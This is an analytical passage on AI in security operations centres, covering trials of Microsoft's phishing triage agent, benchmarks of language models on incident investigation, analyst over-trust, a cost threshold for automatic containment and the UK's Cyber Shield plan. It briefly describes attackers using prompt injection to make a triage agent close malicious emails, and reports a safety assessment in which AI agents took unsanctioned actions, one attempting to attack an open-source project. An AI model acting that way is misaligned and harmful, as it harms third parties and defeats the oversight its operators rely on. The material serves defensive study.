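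Technology affects approval less than it affects the other delays. An organisation can approve a whole class of changes in advance, such as rules that only raise alerts, and keep individual approval for those that block or delete. It can also make changes less disruptive. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the NCSC recommends automatic patching for all devices and, where possible, patching that needs no restart. Avoiding the restart removes the main reason to delay a patch until a quiet time such as Sunday.

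The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned in an August 2026 letter that faster patching could itself disrupt financial firms if their testing and recovery don't adapt (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). If a bank automates installation but still restores failed machines by hand, good updates arrive sooner, but faulty ones also spread faster and recovery is no quicker.

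## Trials of automated triage and response

Software can decide, in place of a SOC's analysts, whether to close an alert and whether to contain a computer or account before anyone has investigated. Researchers and vendors have run several trials of automated alert closing. There is much less evidence on automated containment, so the argument about it depends largely on estimates of the harm each kind of mistake would do.

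### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

Staff at a large company can report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, and most are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts the reports. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how much the agent helps. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 security analysts in the trial came from outside the company.

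Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or harmless, and could earn more by being fast and accurate. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 to be malicious. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order and had no help from the agent.
- A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue.
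- A third group of 59 saw the emails in the same kind of order, but had no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were up to 77% more accurate as measured by F1, which rose from 0.53 to 0.93.

Both figures come partly from a calculation. In the commercial product, the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the rest. In the trial, analysts judged all 25 emails, but Bono calculated the results as if the analysts who had the agent had seen only the emails it classified as malicious.

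Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to this filtering and 17% to the agent's verdicts and reasons. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so a control analyst had to open eight or nine to find one. If the agent is always right, every email left in the queue is malicious.

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, but it is usually less accurate. In Microsoft's own larger samples, roughly 80% of the emails it labelled malicious were malicious, and it caught roughly 80% of all malicious emails. Bono therefore planted some false verdicts with plausible reasons, and recalculated the results for a less accurate agent and for a higher share of malicious emails. The table shows how many times faster analysts found malicious emails than the control group did.

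| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent always right | Agent 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.1 |

For a company whose emails resemble Microsoft's, 5.0 seems a better estimate than 6.5. With the less accurate agent, the gain in F1 also falls, from 77% to 48%. The agent would pass on 80% of malicious emails and the analysts would confirm 88% of those, so together they would catch 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the difference shrank to four percentage points and could have been due to chance. He concludes that the extra productivity doesn't reduce protection, but a trial of this size can't rule out a modest reduction.

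The speed measure also does not account for malicious emails the agent misses. It is the number of malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time, so an agent that wrongly closed half of all malicious emails would score just as well, provided its remaining malicious verdicts were equally reliable.

The emails were a fixed set, and nobody rewrote one after seeing the agent's verdict. An attacker with access to the product could keep rewriting an email, perhaps using prompt injection, until the agent called it harmless. The product would then close the report without showing it to an analyst.

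Microsoft has a commercial interest in these results. It has since extended the agent to some alerts about user accounts and cloud services, and it cites improvements in controlled evaluations on its product page.

### AI agents on longer investigations

Judging an email takes a few minutes, but investigating an intrusion involves a series of questions, and each answer affects the next. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 25 incidents from platforms that train junior analysts. The researchers work at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, and don't sell any of the models.

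The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident correctly, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81% and fully solved 5. Many failures started with one missed step. For example, a model that couldn't extract a malicious file from the network traffic couldn't answer later questions about that file.

The models did much better at triage. GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 network alerts as real or false, and Claude 96. On a second set of 35 alerts, each model missed one of the five real attacks. The test was easier than a live queue because half the alerts in the first set were real and all the traffic came from public datasets, including CIC-IDS2017, whose flaws were discussed earlier.

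Newer models are better at investigating attacks, but their performance is still uneven. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on logs generated for attacks based on published reports. Fewer than one record in a thousand came from the attack. Each agent started with three leads, only one of which was genuine, and had to reconstruct what the attacker did and cite the records that proved each step.

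Across 11 models and several arrangements of the logs, the agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the steps provable from the logs, but cited enough for only 25.0%. The best result came from GPT-6 Astra, which retrieved enough evidence for 80.3% of the steps when given complete logs, compared with 16.4% for a fixed set of searches based on the leads. A supervisor who reads only the report can't check evidence that the agent retrieved but didn't cite.

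Average scores can also hide changes in what an agent finds. Wang and colleagues removed the network logs, kept those from endpoints, and compared results on the steps that either set of logs could prove. The average share of steps with enough cited evidence fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%, but the agents no longer gave enough evidence for 35.5% of the steps they had previously supported. In one case, an agent searched for a web log that was no longer available and never found the endpoint records that would have proved the same step. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, and the main comparisons used only ten attacks, so the exact percentages could change with a different selection. Even so, a SOC that tests an agent on one set of logs should probably test it again after changing what it records.

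Amazon Web Services reported better results for its own agent. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 794 simulated cloud cases based on real incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms. It rejected only 47.8% of false alarms about malicious files being run, which the researchers attribute to limited logs. They estimate that experienced analysts recognise 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms, but this estimate comes from operational records, so the analysts and the agent did not judge the same cases.

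About 60% of the cases in that test were attacks. In the earlier example of a company with 9 real alerts and 10,000 false ones a day, an agent with the same error rates would pass on almost all the real alerts and about 2,660 false ones. This would cut the analysts' work by nearly three-quarters, but only about one in 300 of the remaining alerts would be real.

Automatic classifiers are also less reliable when attacks are rare. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, tested DeepCASE, which groups alerts that occur in similar circumstances. An analyst labels a sample from each group, and the software gives similar alerts the same label. The researchers used 24.5 million alerts from a real SOC and 616 from ten replayed attacks. DeepCASE's verdicts and explanations got worse when harmless alerts greatly outnumbered those caused by attacks.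 Switching off noisy rules helped, so a SOC that automates triage still has a reason to maintain its rules.

### When analysts accept a wrong verdict

Bono's planted errors provide the most direct evidence on whether analysts catch an AI's mistakes. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email, compared with 17% of the control group. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these rates represent roughly 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52, but the difference is still too large to put down to chance. When the agent called a harmless email malicious, 54% of those who saw the verdict misjudged the email, compared with 48% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

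Bono takes this as support for letting the agent close emails by itself, because analysts mostly agree anyway when it judges an email harmless. But the analysts who saw a wrong verdict still caught 54% of those malicious emails, and automatic closure would have caught none. The control group caught 83%, which suggests that a SOC could have analysts check a random sample of closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict. This would take up some of the time saved but would show how often the agent misses an attack.

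Trust in a tool may depend heavily on first impressions. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants triaged simulated alerts with an AI's help. Those who saw it give good advice early often began to accept its recommendations almost automatically, while those who saw it make an early mistake often kept overriding it, even after it had improved. Confident wording also made people more likely to agree. The paper gives no sample size, and some participants weren't SOC analysts, so this is fairly weak evidence about real SOCs.

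The pattern also appears outside security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. An analyst with a long queue has a similar reason to agree with an AI, since closing an alert is usually quicker than investigating it.

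Checking the AI more carefully takes time. In a survey by ISC2, a professional body for security workers, 65% of respondents said they spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% more time reviewing AI output. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* also reports that 89% had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisation. The survey doesn't measure how often this happened, and a single mistake in a year of use would count towards the 89%.

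Human review can also reduce detection. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system whose analysts correctly recognise 90% of real attacks. With very little review, 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events lead to action. If analysts review every alert, those shares fall to 88.5% and 0.7%. These numbers come from a calculation, not a trial, and they leave out the time review takes.

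### When to contain without waiting

A SOC can estimate when waiting for an analyst is likely to do more harm than containing a system by mistake. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the extra loss from waiting if the alert is real, and C the cost of containing the system if the alert is false. The estimate includes no cost for containing a system that is under attack, because the SOC would have had to contain it anyway.

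- Acting at once costs (1 − p)C on average.
- Waiting costs pL on average.

Acting at once is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(L + C) > C, so the SOC should act at once if

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose waiting would cost $500,000. Wrongly isolating an employee's laptop might cost $5,000, and wrongly isolating a critical server $200,000. The table also includes the case where an analyst can respond within minutes, which might reduce the loss from waiting to $20,000.

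| System | C | L | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $5,000 | $500,000 | 1% |
| Critical server | $200,000 | $500,000 | 29% |
| Laptop, analyst available | $5,000 | $20,000 | 20% |
| Critical server, analyst available | $200,000 | $20,000 | 91% |

L is only the extra damage an intrusion does during the wait. A company with short queues therefore has less reason to automate containment, and it may need a lower threshold at night than during the day.

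The rule assumes that the analyst eventually reaches the right answer. If analysts wrongly close 10% of real alerts and each such mistake costs another $2 million, waiting costs an extra $200,000 per real alert on average. L rises to $700,000, and the threshold for the critical server falls to 22%.

The hardest number to estimate is p. A file that a detector scores at 0.9 doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being malicious. In the example with 9 real alerts and 10,000 false ones, p for an average alert is about 0.09%, which is too low to justify isolating even a laptop. If the company isolated a laptop for every alert, it would avoid $4.5 million of losses a day but cause $50 million of disruption.

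Filtering alerts with an agent that had the error rates in the Amazon test would raise p to only 0.33%. An agent that caught as many attacks but passed on only 2% of false alarms would raise it to about 4%, enough to justify automatic containment of laptops but not of critical servers. A high false positive rate therefore limits automatic containment as well as adding to analysts' workload.

### How an attacker can exploit the rule

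An attacker can delay containment without making an intrusion look harmless. Suppose the evidence on a critical server would normally put p at 40%. The attacker might lower it to 20% by using a legitimate administration tool instead of malware. The alert still looks serious, but p is now below the 29% threshold, so the system waits for an analyst. To cause the same delay on a laptop, the attacker would have to get p below 1%. The rule therefore makes delay easiest on the systems that would be most disruptive to isolate, which are often the ones attackers most want.

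An attacker may also be able to distort the records used to estimate p. Suppose 10 of the last 200 alerts of one type were real, so the defender sets p at 5%. If the attacker triggers 1,800 more false alerts of that type, the estimate falls to 0.5%, and the system stops isolating laptops in response to those alerts. The defender could guard against this by counting a burst of alerts from one source as a single case.

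The opposite strategy is to provoke wrongful containment. With a threshold of 1%, a company accepts up to 99 wrongful isolations for each real attack it contains. That may be reasonable when false alarms are accidental, but an attacker may be able to cause them deliberately, for example by sending employees harmless files that the detector flags as malicious. Isolating 100 laptops would cost the company $500,000, even though the attacker had not broken into any of them. The cost could be higher if all 100 belonged to the payroll department, because colleagues could not take over each other's work.

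A company can limit this damage by capping the number of computers that software may isolate in an hour. However, an attacker could use up the limit with false alarms before starting the real attack. A separate limit for each part of the network would make this harder.

Another option is to isolate a server for 15 minutes and then reconnect it unless an analyst confirms the attack. If this reduced C from $200,000 to $20,000, the threshold would fall from 29% to about 4%. It would work only if an analyst could decide in that time, and an attacker who knew the limit might wait for the server to be reconnected.

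None of the trials described so far included an attacker who tried to delay or provoke containment, so there is little basis for estimating how often either strategy would succeed.

### The UK's Cyber Shield

The most ambitious plan for automated defence is the UK's Cyber Shield, which ministers and officials first described in spring 2026. It would use AI agents to find weaknesses in government networks and critical services such as energy, water and healthcare, and to respond to attacks on them. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, wants it operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

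The NCSC, part of GCHQ, gave its reasons in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the NCSC argued AI already lets attackers do in minutes some work that used to take weeks. The NCSC also expects fully autonomous attacks soon, which would leave people less time to respond. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* points to a joint article with the NCSC that makes a wider case for using AI to secure systems, investigate threats and automate responses.

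AISI's Zero Energy results support the concern about attackers' capabilities. They don't show that defensive agents would stop such attacks, and the NCSC has not published a trial of Cyber Shield.

Under the plan, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks, within limits set by each organisation, the government or regulators. The agents would share what they learned, so that defending one organisation against an attack could help protect others. The system would also scan important UK internet addresses for weaknesses and could block malicious websites across the country.

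Sharing and national blocking could stop an attacker from using the same method on one victim after another, but they would also spread mistakes. A blocked website is easy to unblock, but every organisation that relied on it would lose access at once, much as the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 affected customers worldwide within minutes. An attacker might place malware on a widely used legitimate site to get it blocked. In the containment rule, C for a national action includes the harm to everyone it affects, so the action needs stronger evidence than it would in one company.

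The NCSC acknowledges "significant delivery challenges". In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, people from the security industry welcome the aim but raise several practical objections:

- Michael Adjej of Illumio argues that old systems and slow patching will prevent many organisations from responding at machine speed. He also doubts that public bodies can afford to keep paying for AI on this scale.
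- Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks who will act on all the weaknesses that the agents find.
- Michael Jepson of CybaVerse says organisations more often fall victim to weak passwords, poor monitoring and incorrect settings than to sophisticated AI attacks.

These critics work for companies that sell security products or services, so they also have an interest in where the money goes. Jepson's point fits Mandiant's finding that most successful intrusions in 2025 came from ordinary failures. That is a good reason to fix those failures first, but AI attackers may become more common before Cyber Shield is ready. Marriott's objection seems harder to answer, because finding weaknesses faster doesn't help much if each repair still has to wait for approval and a maintenance window.

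### Limits on what agents may do

The NCSC also advises organisations to restrict their own AI agents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* summarises its interim advice, which is to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, limit its access, keep people overseeing it, record its actions and be able to shut it down quickly. The advice is compatible with Cyber Shield, whose agents would also have limits, but the two are in tension when an attack leaves no time for oversight.

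The advice followed a government-backed safety assessment in July 2026, in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions involving real people or organisations 19 times across ten runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to attack an open-source software project. The attempt failed, and researchers found no evidence of real harm. The assessment shows that agents can go beyond their task, but not how often a defensive agent would do so.

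An emergency shutdown stops the agent from making more mistakes but does not reverse earlier ones. It also removes whatever protection the agent was providing. An attacker who could make the agent behave erratically might get it switched off, so the defenders need a way to keep working without it.

Many practitioners also want strict limits on language models. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who had used the models and worked in SOCs at 17 organisations. The interviewees valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. As they considered delegating more, they worried less about false alarms and more about missed attacks. They were still willing to adopt the models, partly because they felt competition left them little choice.

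*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar caution in 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work. People mostly described using the models to support their own decisions, and rarely gave them full control over a response. The posts date from December 2022 to September 2025, so they don't reflect experience with the newest models. The researchers also couldn't verify the posters' jobs.

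### Automating only what can be undone

Badlani and Bansal (2026), who work in security at the software companies Figma and Webflow, propose a compromise in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*. The need for human approval would depend mainly on how hard a mistaken action is to undo. Software would triage alerts, search logs and collect background information without approval. People would still decide whether to isolate important servers, disable privileged accounts or delete data.

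To argue for speed, they cite JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig described in July 2026. An AI agent ran the attack without human direction, and when one login attempt failed, it found a working alternative in 31 seconds. An approval process that takes half an hour would be far too slow against such an attacker. The evidence for their solution is weaker, and comes mainly from their own experience, vendors' figures and Microsoft's phishing trial, in which analysts did not have to contain any systems.

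CrowdStrike claims that its AI triages alerts with more than 98% accuracy. Badlani and Bansal urge caution about vendors' claims, and this figure means little without the share of alerts that were real. If fewer than 2% were real, a tool that closed every alert would also be more than 98% accurate.

The containment rule supports the proposal, because an action that is easy to undo usually has a low C. Badlani and Bansal point out that the same action can be easy to undo at one company and hard at another. Disabling an account does little harm if software can restore access immediately, but much more if the employee has to wait two days for a replacement login. A company could therefore safely automate more containment if it restored accounts and computers faster.

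However, the proposal requires a person to approve isolating a production server, which may be the most urgent action against an attacker like JadePuffer. Under the containment rule, software should isolate even a critical server if the evidence is strong enough. A temporary block might be a better compromise than always waiting for approval.

Badlani and Bansal propose introducing automation gradually. At first, the AI would only make recommendations, which the team would compare with their own decisions. It would then gain permission to act on one type of alert at a time, once it had reached an agreed level of accuracy. This would catch many ordinary mistakes, but a trial period without attackers who adapt to the AI can't show how well it would resist them.

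Treating triage as reversible is also risky. The SOC can reopen a wrongly closed alert only if someone finds the mistake, and by then the attacker may have stolen data or moved to other systems. Badlani and Bansal propose giving analysts a representative sample of the alerts the AI handled, as well as the difficult cases. But if only one closed alert in several thousand is a missed attack, the sample would have to be very large to find one.
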